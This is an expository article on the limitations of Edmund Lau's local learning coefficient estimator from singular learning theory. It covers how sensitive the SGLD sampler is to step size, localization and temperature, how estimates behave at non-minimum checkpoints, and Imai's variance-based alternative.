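# Criticisms and limitations of Edmund Lau's local learning coefficient estimator

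## What the local learning coefficient is and how Lau's estimator works

The local learning coefficient (LLC), or λ, measures how complex a trained neural network is near its current parameters. It comes from singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Calculating λ exactly is impractical for most networks, so researchers estimate it, usually with a procedure by Edmund Lau and co-authors. A sampler takes small noisy steps around the trained parameters, and the average rise in the loss over those steps gives the estimate, λ̂. Doubts about these estimates concern the sampler's settings, the use of the procedure at parameters that are not a minimum of the loss, and how relevant the underlying theory is to deep learning.

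Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) proposed the estimator in a University of Melbourne preprint, *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*. Their stated aim was an estimate that would be lower, on average, for whichever of two solutions had the lower λ; the exact value mattered less. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) applied the method to deep linear networks (layered networks without nonlinear functions) of up to 100 million parameters, where they could compare λ̂ with known values of λ. The conference version of the 2023 preprint, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman, Wang, Murfet and Wei, 2025), appeared in May 2025 at AISTATS, a statistics and machine learning conference. It presents λ as a general complexity measure for deep networks and adds estimates for image models and a small language model.

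### Singular models and the volume of good parameters

In a regular statistical model, every parameter setting gives a different probability distribution, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best setting. A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks easily fail the first. For example, a ReLU unit passes positive inputs on and outputs zero for negative ones, so doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes.

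The definition of λ starts from a local minimum w\* of the population loss, and from a small region around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings in that region whose loss is within ε of the loss at w\*. (Here ε is a tolerance on the loss. The same letter stands for the sampler's step size further on, and the two have nothing to do with each other.) As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

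where c is a positive constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. When m = 1 this reduces to V(ε) ∝ ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient at w\*.

Furman and Lau illustrate the local learning coefficient, λ, with two losses in two parameters. For w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross around them. The area of the cross shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Dividing ε by sixteen reduces the disc to a sixteenth of its area but the cross only to half. A low λ therefore means that the region of nearly optimal parameters shrinks slowly as ε decreases. Furman and Lau also describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter setting when an already small error is halved.

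A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, because its low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose width in each of the d directions is proportional to √ε. For these models, λ gives no more information than the parameter count. Singular models can have a much lower λ. When the loss is a sum of one term per direction, a direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, one in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and one that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*).

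λ is sometimes a count of the directions that matter, but not always, as an example from Lau and colleagues shows. The loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴ is zero along the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. On the line, one direction is free and the other is quadratic, so λ = 1/2. The origin is an isolated point with no free direction, so a count of free directions would rank it as the more tightly constrained solution. But the loss near the origin grows as the eighth power of the distance, which gives a lower λ of 1/4. Older measures of flatness rely on the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), which is zero at the origin and would also be zero if the loss grew as the fourth power, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

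### Why λ acts as a cost in Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner keeps a whole distribution over parameters, the posterior, which gives more weight to settings with lower training loss. How much of that weight falls near w\* depends on a quantity called the free energy, minus the logarithm of the total unnormalised weight in the region. To leading order Watanabe's formula for it is

F ≈ n·Lₙ(w\*) + λ log n

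with n the number of training examples and Lₙ the training loss. A region with low free energy holds a large share of the posterior. The first term penalises poor fit and the second penalises a high λ, in the same place where the older Bayesian information criterion has d/2. This is the sense in which λ is a complexity cost.

More data shifts the posterior from simple solutions towards accurate ones. Suppose one minimum has a λ that is higher by 10 than another's. With 10,000 examples, its λ log n term is larger by 10 × log 10,000, or about 92, so it needs a loss lower by about 0.009 per example to hold an equal share of the posterior. With a million examples, a loss lower by about 0.00014 is enough. Lau and colleagues caution that a lower λ is evidence of greater posterior weight only when the points compared have the same population loss, a condition later users can easily miss. Watanabe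 also proved that λ governs the generalisation error of a Bayesian learner through a term λ/n, but whether this carries over to networks trained by gradient descent is disputed.

### From the free energy to an estimator

The only known general method for calculating λ exactly is a resolution of singularities, an algebraic change of coordinates that turns the loss into a product of powers. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, call the problem intractable in general. Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for deep linear networks and some three-layer networks. For three-layer networks with a broader range of activation functions, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives an upper bound on λ.

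Lau's estimator uses an average that a sampler can approximate. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) considered a softened posterior that weights each setting w by exp(−nβLₙ(w)) times a prior. A smaller inverse temperature β lets the distribution spread to higher losses. Watanabe proved that at β = 1/log n, the average of n·Lₙ(w) over this distribution has the same two leading terms as the free energy, n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n, where w₀ is a true minimum. Subtracting the first term and dividing by log n leaves λ.

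The volume law explains why this works. If the volume of parameter space with excess loss below t scales as t^λ, then the density at excess loss t scales as t^(λ−1). Weighting this density by exp(−nβt) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ. In a regular model, each of the d directions contributes 1/(2nβ) to the average, so the product is d/2, the correct value of λ for such a model.

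Lau and colleagues made this local. They added a quadratic pull towards w\*, so that the sampler draws from a distribution with density proportional to

exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖² )

and they defined the estimate as

λ̂ = nβ · [ average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w\*) ].

To draw the samples they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added on purpose. Each step changes the parameters by

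Δw = (ε/2) · [ −nβ·∇L_B(w) + γ·(w\* − w) ] + Gaussian noise of variance ε

where L_B is the average loss on a random minibatch of the data. Three settings appear in the update. The step size ε scales both the move and the noise, the localization strength γ is the strength of the pull back to w\*, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly low loss counts. The sampler starts at w\*, the program records the minibatch loss at each step and averages these losses, and it then subtracts the loss of w\* on the full dataset and multiplies by nβ.

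In one of the original experiments, Lau and colleagues trained a network of about 1.9 million parameters on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They ran SGLD for 400 steps with minibatches of 512, γ = 100 and ε = 0.00001, and got estimates on the order of 1,000, a tiny fraction of the parameter count. With n = 60,000 and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 5,450, so an estimate of 1,000 corresponds to an average rise in loss of roughly 0.18. Later users often choose nβ more freely. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that they do so because SGLD behaves better at other temperatures, and notes that Watanabe's theorem also holds for β = β₀/log n with a constant β₀ other than 1.

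Researchers use the estimates mainly to compare networks and to follow one network through training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks λ̂ alongside changes in a model's structure and behaviour, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compares it with how far the Pythia language models can be compressed. According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have now applied the estimator to Pythia models as large as 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion.

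### What stands between λ and the number computed

The true λ depends only on the population loss around w\*, but the estimate also depends on the step size, the localization strength and the number of samples, as *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an early and friendly guide to the method, noted. The two differ because the procedure replaces parts of the theory with something a computer can handle in five places.

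The theory restricts the parameters to a closed ball around w\* in which no setting has a lower population loss than w\*. Lau's estimator replaces the ball with a Gaussian pull toward w\*, which makes distant settings unlikely but doesn't rule them out, so a sampler can move into a neighbouring valley that the definition excludes. Hitchcock and Hoogland, who use the same pull, acknowledge that it departs from the theory. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the replacement does not change the coefficient under certain conditions on γ, the strength of the pull, but they leave the proof to future work.

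Watanabe's average, an information criterion for the free energy, agrees with the free energy only in its leading terms, and only as n grows. The theorem includes a random error which, after division by log n, has a typical size of at most about √(λ/(2 log n)) if the model can represent the true distribution. For λ = 1,000 and 60,000 examples, that is about 7, which is harmless. The remaining error also shrinks after the division, but only as 1/log n, and log n for 60,000 examples is just 11. This raises questions about finite data and the choice of temperature. The theorem also requires a technical condition on the loss (relatively finite variance), and Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

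The estimator uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) in place of exact sampling. Even with gradients from the full dataset, Langevin steps of finite size do not sample exactly from the intended distribution, and a chain of a few hundred or a few thousand steps may not have converged. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the existing convergence theorems for SGLD rest on assumptions that degenerate losses probably violate. Most networks also have no known learning coefficient to check the estimates against. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that this makes convergence hard to measure and the settings resource-intensive to calibrate.

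The estimator uses minibatch losses instead of full losses in both the gradient and the recorded losses. In the gradient, minibatches add noise that the update formula does not account for, and Furman and Lau state that the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling is lost. Minibatches do less harm in the recorded losses, because a random minibatch's loss equals the full loss on average, so the noise makes λ̂ less precise without biasing it. However, *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that this noise does bias an estimator based on the variance of the loss, which has to subtract the bias.

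In the theory, w\* is a local minimum of the population loss, which nobody can observe, so in practice people use the parameter where training stopped. Lau and colleagues assume that the minimum of the training loss near w\* can take its place, but Watanabe had already objected to a similar substitution. In regular models that can represent the true distribution, n times the gap in training loss between the true minimum and the best-fitting parameter averages about d/2. In singular models it is much larger, and Watanabe concluded that the replacement "is not appropriate in singular model evaluation". This scaled gap stays bounded as n grows, so dividing by log n eventually removes it, though slowly. A checkpoint from the middle of training raises a harder problem, because it may not be close to a minimum of either loss.

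## How far the estimate depends on step size, localization and temperature

The sampler's settings can move λ̂ well away from λ even on the simplest of losses. Take a single parameter w with loss aw²/2, which has its minimum at w\* = 0. The true λ is 1/2, whatever the curvature a. Lau's procedure samples w from a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβa + γ), so a perfect sampler would return

λ̂ = ½ · nβa / (nβa + γ).

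With a = 1 and nβ = 30, the estimate is 0.48 for a localization strength of γ = 1 and 0.25 for γ = 30. At γ = 30, the localization term pulls towards w\* as strongly as the loss does, and the estimate is half the true value of 0.5.

For a loss with many independent quadratic directions, λ̂ is a sum with one term per direction. Directions whose curvature is far above γ/(nβ) add almost 1/2 each, and those far below it add almost nothing. In the true λ, every direction with positive curvature adds exactly 1/2, however small the curvature. Lau and colleagues also prove that the true λ stays the same when a parameter's units change. The estimate at a fixed γ can change, because changing the units changes the curvature.

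Lau and colleagues warn that too large a γ can overwhelm the gradient of the loss, and for troublesome runs they advise values between 1 and 10. Their theory doesn't determine a value. Watanabe's proofs give the version with the Gaussian pull its own coefficient, which is conjectured but not proved to equal λ. The quadratic example agrees with the conjecture, since for any fixed γ the fraction nβa/(nβa + γ) tends to 1 as nβ grows. But if a second minimum lies at distance r from w\* and its loss is lower by δ, the sampling density there is exp(nβδ − γr²/2) times the density at w\*, so as nβ grows, a fixed γ eventually fails to keep the distribution near w\*. A γ that grows in proportion to nβ could keep it there, but then the fraction would no longer tend to 1. Even a proof of the conjecture would apply only in the limit of infinite data, so it wouldn't settle which γ to use with 60,000 images.

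### Step size and chain length

SGLD adds its own errors. In the quadratic example, each step multiplies w by 1 − εh/2, where h = nβa + γ, and adds noise of variance ε. The variance of w settles at 1/h divided by 1 − εh/4, so finite steps inflate the estimate by a factor of 1/(1 − εh/4). The estimate is about 3% too high at εh = 0.1 and doubles at εh = 2, and the chain diverges at εh = 4.

Short chains bias the estimate in the other direction. The sampler starts exactly at w\*, so the variance grows from zero and takes a few multiples of 1/(εh) steps to settle. With h = 31 and ε = 0.0001, the variance reaches 95% of its final value after 1,000 steps, but its average over those steps is only 69%. This is why Lau and colleagues advise discarding the early samples.

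In a network, the same step size ε applies in every direction. The steepest direction limits how large ε can be, and the flattest direction that matters then determines how long the chain must run. Suppose h varies by a factor of 10,000 across directions, and ε is small enough to keep εh at 0.4 in the steepest direction, which inflates the variance there by 11%. The flattest direction then needs 25,000 steps to reach 63% of its final variance.

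Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. They report that the estimate comes out too low when the step size is too small, and that it comes out too high or overflows numerically when the step size is too large. They recommend a diagnostic from Metropolis-adjusted Langevin sampling, which accepts or rejects each proposed step to correct the error caused by finite steps. SGLD omits this check, but one can still calculate how often the check would have accepted SGLD's steps. They aim for an average acceptance rate of 0.9 to 0.95.

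The September 2024 version of their paper mistakenly recommends increasing the step size when acceptance is below this range and considering a decrease when it is above. Low acceptance means large numerical error, as the same appendix explains, so the remedy is a smaller step. The acceptance formula there also uses a step size equal to half the ε of the SGLD update, so a reader who inserts ε unchanged gets the wrong acceptance rate.

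The estimate is less sensitive to some other settings. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* found that minibatch size had a negligible effect over the range it tested, and that the size of the dataset the minibatches were drawn from mattered little above a threshold.

### Temperature

The inverse temperature determines how far above the minimum loss the samples go. For the loss aw² + w⁴ with a = 0.01, the true λ is 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. Beyond |w| = 0.1 the quartic term is larger, and a purely quartic loss has λ = 1/4. With exact sampling and no localization, λ̂ is about 0.26 at nβ = 30, 0.37 at nβ = 10,000 and 0.49 at nβ = 1,000,000. Under the standard choice β = 1/log n, reaching an nβ of a million takes about 17 million training examples.

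Using β = β₀/log n instead allows a smaller β₀, which makes the estimate less noisy because the variance bound in Hitchcock and Hoogland's version of Watanabe's theorem is proportional to β₀. A smaller β₀ also reduces h, which permits larger steps. However, it introduces a finite-sample error like the one in the quartic example, and a theorem about the limit of large n does not cover that error.

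Many users go further and fix nβ itself, often at 30. If nβ stays at 30 while n grows, β₀ shrinks towards zero and the theorem no longer applies. In the example above, λ̂ would stay at 0.26 however much data was added. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* treats the temperature as a resolution at which to examine the loss. On that reading, 0.26 describes the valley soundly at a coarse scale, but it is still not an estimate of λ.

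### Tests on networks with a known coefficient

Deep linear networks offer the best check on the estimates because Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for their learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, with up to 40 layers in the largest class. They drew the weights at random and lowered the rank of about half the weight matrices, which makes the true function simpler and the minimum more degenerate. They used each network to label 100,000 or a million random inputs, then ran SGLD with γ = 1 and kept only the last tenth of each chain.

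They made the comparison twice, starting the sampler first at the parameters that had generated the data, an exact global minimum of the population loss, and then at parameters that ordinary training had found after 50,000 steps. Both times, the estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range of sizes. The second result answers Lau and colleagues' own worry that using the same data to find the minimum and to measure it might distort the estimate.

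These tests are strong evidence that the procedure can work at scale, though conditions were favourable because the model could represent the true function exactly and the labels had no added noise. Lau and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each size class, from ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷ with 10,000 steps for the smallest networks to ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ with 50,000 steps for the largest, and they insist that such tuning is necessary. Some chains still diverged, and acceptance rates within a class had a tail of low values, a sign that one step size did not suit every network. Lau and colleagues' tuning advice also comes largely from experience with deep linear networks, so these tests can't show how well it carries over to other models. A smaller problem is that Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all global minima, while the sampler estimated the coefficient at a randomly chosen one.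 They expect the difference to be small but are not certain.

Hitchcock and Hoogland turned the same idea into a benchmark for samplers. They generated 100 problems in each of four size classes, from 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and ran five samplers on them at many step sizes, all with γ = 1, β = 1/log n and 50,000 steps. Every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD a significant fraction of runs diverged at such step sizes. The quadratic example suggests that this happens because the estimate is too low at safe step sizes, where the flatter directions have not settled by the end of the chain, and rises to the right level only when the steepest directions are close to instability. The average also leaves out the runs that diverged, since they returned no number.

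Two samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter did better. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so it takes smaller steps in steep directions and larger ones in flat directions. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and its errors varied less from network to network. Its failures were also easy to spot, because above a certain step size its estimates jumped to orders of magnitude more than d/2, the largest value λ can take. The other sampler, modelled on the Adam optimizer, was about as accurate but deteriorated gradually, which makes a bad setting harder to notice when the true value is unknown. The advantage of both was less clear at 100,000 parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland also found RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD more stable on a four-layer language model, where there is no true value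 to compare with.

No theorem explains these successes. The loss of a deep linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this violates the conditions of the standard convergence theorems, and they cite earlier work proving that Langevin steps on such losses can diverge. With the loss w⁴, for example, a gradient step from any point further than 1/√(εnβ) from zero overshoots zero and lands further out than it began, and the next step overshoots by more. With ε = 0.0001 and nβ = 30, this distance is about 18, while typical samples lie within about 0.25 of zero. Given unlimited time, the noise would carry the chain past this distance, but in a few thousand steps it practically never does.

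### The settings people use

Published localization strengths vary enormously, and differences in notation obscure some of the variation. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) and *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* both list 0.01 for the same kind of model, but the second paper's figure is εγ/2. With its step size of 0.0003, that corresponds to γ ≈ 67 in Lau's convention, more than 6,000 times the first paper's value. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, used γ = 5 for small networks that learn modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder).

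The table converts these settings to Lau's convention and adds two lengths. In a direction that does not affect the loss, the localization pull alone would limit the sampler's spread to a standard deviation of 1/√γ, while a chain of T steps without the pull would wander about √(εT). The smaller length roughly determines how far the chain gets.

| Source and network | γ | nβ | ε | Steps T | 1/√γ | √(εT) |
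|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear, 100 million parameters | 1 | 72,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 image classifier | 1 | 4,600 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 1 | 0.02 |
| *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, regression transformer | 67 | – | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,000 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 0.01 | 30 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,500 | 10 | 0.27 |
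| Cullen and colleagues, modular addition | 5 | 30 | 10⁻⁴ | 700 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

In four of the five rows, the chain stops before the pull has taken full effect. Those samplers stay local mostly because of the step size and the length of the chain, neither of which appears in the definition of the distribution they are supposed to sample. This need not distort the estimate, because moving along flat directions does not change the loss. But it means that a longer run can reach new regions as well as reduce noise. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the question of which region a chain effectively covers a central open problem.

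Researchers have developed rules for choosing the settings. Lau and colleagues lengthen the chain until the recorded loss stops rising, and they warn that even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* sweeps ε and nβ on a few checkpoints to find a plateau, a range of ε over which λ̂ hardly changes. It then takes the largest nβ that still allows a plateau, and the largest ε on that plateau. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports separate settings for each experiment, chosen to keep the sampler numerically stable.

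A plateau in λ̂ as ε varies is good evidence that the sampler has settled, but it doesn't show that γ or nβ is well chosen. In the quadratic example with γ = 30 and nβ = 30, λ̂ would still have a perfectly flat plateau at 0.25. A plateau can also appear too early if some directions in a network are steep and others are a thousand times flatter. λ̂ then levels off once the sampler has settled in the steep directions, and rises again only in much longer chains.

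λ̂ may have no plateau in γ from which to read off a value. Cullen and colleagues swept the sampler's settings and found that λ̂ was roughly linear in the logarithm of γ. The quadratic formula would produce such a line if a network's curvatures were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, since each tenfold increase in γ would then suppress the same number of directions. Cullen and colleagues concluded that the settings should stay fixed across all runs and that absolute values should be treated as known only up to a scale that depends on the estimator.

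### Comparisons under fixed settings

Most users deal with this problem by comparing estimates instead of relying on their absolute values. Lau and colleagues concede that they can't calibrate estimates for networks such as ResNet18, whose true λ is unknown, but they find value in comparing networks that share a context and differ in one factor. Such comparisons remain valid if the settings distort every estimate by the same factor. Cullen and colleagues relied on this when they tested a formula that predicts λ for their modular-addition networks. The formula is linear in the width of the network and nearly linear in the modulus. The estimates rose in a straight line with each, and a common factor would have changed only the slope.

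Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the reply by checking, for every pair of networks in a size class, whether the estimates came out in the same order as the true values. In the larger classes, the two adaptive samplers usually got the order right over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They did so even at step sizes too small to give accurate values, so ordering networks is easier than measuring their coefficients accurately. But the networks in a class varied widely, in the largest from 2 to 40 layers and from 500 to 3,000 units per layer, so the true values in many pairs were probably far apart. Those of two checkpoints of the same network can be much closer.

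Ranking models by λ can be easy, even without the estimator. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) calibrated the estimator on 14 small linear models with known λ between 9 and 25. It recovered 99% of the true value on average, and its rank correlation with λ was 0.98. Multiplying the width of the hidden layer by the rank of the true function gave a rank correlation of 0.99.

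Using the same settings for two networks can still rank them in the wrong order if the settings distort their estimates by different amounts. Suppose network A has 10 quadratic directions of curvature 1, so λ = 5, and network B has 12 of curvature 0.1, so λ = 6. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, exact sampling gives estimates of 4.3 for A and 2.3 for B, which reverses their order. With γ lowered to 0.1, the estimates are 5.0 and 5.8, which is the correct order.

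How often this happens in practice is unknown, but the conditions for it are common. Curvature changes during training and with learning rate and width. Lau and colleagues write that local geometry varies significantly between models and between regions of parameter space, and that different model sizes need different settings. This rules out fixed settings for any comparison across a wide range of sizes. In their ResNet18 experiments, they calibrated once per set of runs, then removed by hand the chains that diverged or gave negative estimates. They report that these chains were rare enough that they widened the error bars but did not change the curves.

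Shirodkar and Narayanan may have found a case where the estimator fails in a nonlinear network. They trained transformers of four widths on modular addition, with 30 random seeds for each width, and the calibrated estimates did not order the networks by width. Sampling nine times as much did not change this. They were promoting another measure, which needs less computation and did separate the widths. Nobody knows the true λ of these transformers, so the estimates could be correct in showing no such order. Cullen and colleagues had found a clear rise with width on the same task, in a different architecture. Repeating a comparison at several values of γ and nβ would show whether its order depends on them. For a claim that rests on order alone, this check is more relevant than running a longer chain.

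## What an estimate means when the network is not at a local minimum

The theory defines λ only at a local minimum of the population loss, but researchers routinely apply the estimator elsewhere. Lau and colleagues estimated λ at regular intervals throughout training in their ResNet18 experiments. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning and tracks λ̂ while an agent learns to reach a goal in a small grid world. A network is usually not at a local minimum if further training soon lowers its loss, or if its training was stopped early.

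When the network is not at a local minimum, there is no λ for λ̂ to approximate. If the loss decreases in some direction from w\*, the parameter settings with loss below L(w\*) + ε include a downhill region whose volume does not shrink to zero with ε. The volume law would then give an exponent of zero for every such network, however complex. The estimator still returns a number, because it needs only a starting point and a sampler.

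### What a slope does to the estimate

Cai works out this number for the simplest slope, a loss that is exactly linear near the checkpoint, with gradient g and no curvature. The localization pull balances the slope at a distance of nβ‖g‖/γ downhill, and the samples form a Gaussian around that point. Their average loss is lower than the checkpoint's by nβ‖g‖²/γ, so

λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

With nβ = 30, ‖g‖ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the estimate is −9, and raising γ to 10 changes it to −0.9. Neither value contains information about degeneracy, because the formula's result does not depend on the number of parameters.

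These values are for a chain that has run to equilibrium. With γ = 1 and a step size of 0.0001, λ̂ would be about −0.2 after 1,000 steps, −1.9 after 10,000 and −7.2 after 100,000. A longer chain improves the estimate at a local minimum, but on a slope it takes the sampler further downhill.

Cai also gives an exact decomposition for a loss with both slope and curvature. For a single direction with curvature a and slope g, it reduces to

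λ̂ = ½ · nβa/(nβa + γ) − (nβ)²g² · (nβa + 2γ) / (2(nβa + γ)²).

The first term is the estimate at a quadratic minimum. The second is the effect of the slope, and it lowers the estimate whenever a is zero or positive. The contributions of separate directions add up, so a slope can distort λ̂ without making it negative. With 100 directions of curvature 1, nβ = 30 and γ = 1, λ is 50 and λ̂ is 48.4 at the minimum. Adding one direction with a slope of 0.1 and no curvature lowers λ̂ to 39.4, which still looks like an ordinary estimate.

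*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the best-known findings made with the estimator, "opposing staircases", in which the loss drops in sudden steps while λ̂ jumps upwards. Elliott and colleagues observed the same pattern in reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. Both groups interpret the jumps as rising complexity. But a gradient that shrinks during training would also raise λ̂, by removing a negative term, even if the curvature never changed.

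### Negative estimates in a toy model

Chen and colleagues studied a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. They identified many of its critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, and derived λ exactly for some of them. They also estimated λ along 400 training runs, using the same sampler settings throughout. Some estimates at critical points with high loss were negative because the step size was too large there. The sampler moved to a region of lower loss, so its average loss fell below the starting value.

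To fix this, Chen and colleagues chose separate step sizes, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, for groups of critical points with similar losses. They ran ten chains of 10,000 steps at each point and discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. At the three points with the lowest loss, the estimates were 7.7, 9.9 and 9.0, against true values of 7, 8.5 and 8.5. The points with higher loss had lower estimates, as they expected, though nobody has derived the exact coefficients of those points for six features. They report that the estimates were in the correct order even in the runs with negative values.

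The order of the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. In the repaired runs, the smallest step sizes were used at the points where Chen and colleagues expected the lowest λ, and small steps lower the estimate when the chain is too short to settle. With their 5,000 examples and β = 1/log n, a direction of curvature 0.5 would contribute about 48% of its full value at the smallest step size and 99% at the largest, if every sample is included in the average. In the unrepaired runs, a sampler that starts at a higher loss has further to fall, which also lowers λ̂. The order may well be right, but differences in loss alone could have produced a similar one.

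Lau and colleagues discuss three remedies for negative estimates, each with a drawback. A smaller step size or a shorter chain keeps the sampler near its starting point but may leave the surroundings unexplored. A larger γ also keeps it close but may overwhelm the loss. For chains that fall to a lower loss, they advise reducing the step size gradually and lengthening the chain to compensate. This suits a sampler that has jumped out of a genuine minimum because its steps were too large. If the network is on a slope instead, a longer chain only brings λ̂ closer to −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. Discarding bad chains doesn't solve the problem either, because chains that slid only part of the way remain in the average.

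### Estimating from the variance instead

In 2019 Toru Imai proposed an estimator that doesn't use the loss at w\* at all:

λ̂ = (nβ)² · [ variance of Lₙ(w) over the samples ].

The gamma distribution behind Lau's estimator has variance λ/(nβ)², so the variance gives λ just as the mean does. According to Cai, Imai proved under the assumptions of singular learning theory that the variance formula converges to λ when β = c/log n. Adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance, so the formula needs no baseline.

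The variance formula's weakness is that it multiplies minibatch noise by (nβ)². Cai's correction evaluates the loss at each sampled setting on many fresh minibatches, measures how much the results differ, and subtracts the noise's contribution to the variance. Cai proves that this gives an unbiased estimate of the loss's variance along the sampler's path if the evaluation minibatches are independent of those used for the gradients. On a noisy version of the loss w², where λ = 1/2, the uncorrected formula gave 6.8 and the corrected one gave 0.58.

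Cai then trained five three-layer networks on MNIST for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and ran five chains from each checkpoint, with nβ = 10,000. The table gives averages over the five networks. The first three columns of estimates use the average loss, as Lau's estimator does, and differ only in the baseline.

| Epoch | Baseline: loss at the checkpoint (Lau's choice) | Baseline: lowest loss on the chain | Baseline: lowest loss on the epoch-100 chain | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
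|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

The same samples give an estimate that rises during training with Lau's baseline but falls with the other two. With Lau's baseline, the estimate was −15,513 at initialization and −3,161 at epoch 1. The epoch 1 value means that the sampler's average loss was 0.32 below the checkpoint's loss of 0.79, so the sampler had in effect continued to train the network.

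The corrected variance has a different shape. It falls to a minimum between epochs 37 and 49, depending on the network, and then rises by 28% to 39% by epoch 100. This rise doesn't appear in the uncorrected variance, because minibatch noise makes up 77.5% of that variance at epoch 40 and then declines. However, the correction takes a lot of computation, using 512 minibatches of 64 images, or 32,768 images, at every step. Evaluating all 60,000 training images would have taken less than twice as much work and left no minibatch noise to correct, so the method makes more sense for datasets too large to evaluate in full at every step.

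The correction doesn't remove the effect of a slope. For a linear loss, the variance formula gives +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, so Imai's estimator gives +9 for the checkpoint where Lau's gave −9. The variance formula does much better when the checkpoint is on the side of a valley and the samples can reach the bottom. With a = 1, g = 0.1, nβ = 30 and γ = 1, it gives 0.47 and Lau's estimator gives 0.33, while λ at the bottom is 0.5. There, the samples gather near the bottom wherever the chain starts, and the main error in Lau's estimate comes from the baseline.

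Cai tested whether the late rise in the estimate on MNIST was a slope effect by subtracting the linear part of the loss at each checkpoint. The rise then remained in only two of the five networks. The corrected estimate at epoch 100 also rose from 70 to 894 as Cai widened the localization eightfold. Cai therefore treats the curve as a diagnostic at a stated scale, not as λ. The estimate also still has errors from finite steps, short chains and noisy gradients.

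### The argument from effective distributions

Defenders of estimates made during training point out that these often look stable and informative even where the theory doesn't apply. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* acknowledges that this is surprising and speculates that the procedure measures the coefficient of some other loss function, for which the checkpoint is at a critical point. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* develops this idea mathematically for models that predict sequences, such as language models.

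The argument begins by splitting the data distribution into patterns of different strength, called modes. A simple example is a pair of tokens (words or word fragments) that occur only together, and the strength of this mode is the square root of the pair's probability. Leaving out the weak modes gives a coarser "effective" distribution with its own loss. A network that has learned the strong patterns but not the weak ones could be at a minimum of the effective loss even though the true loss still slopes at that point.

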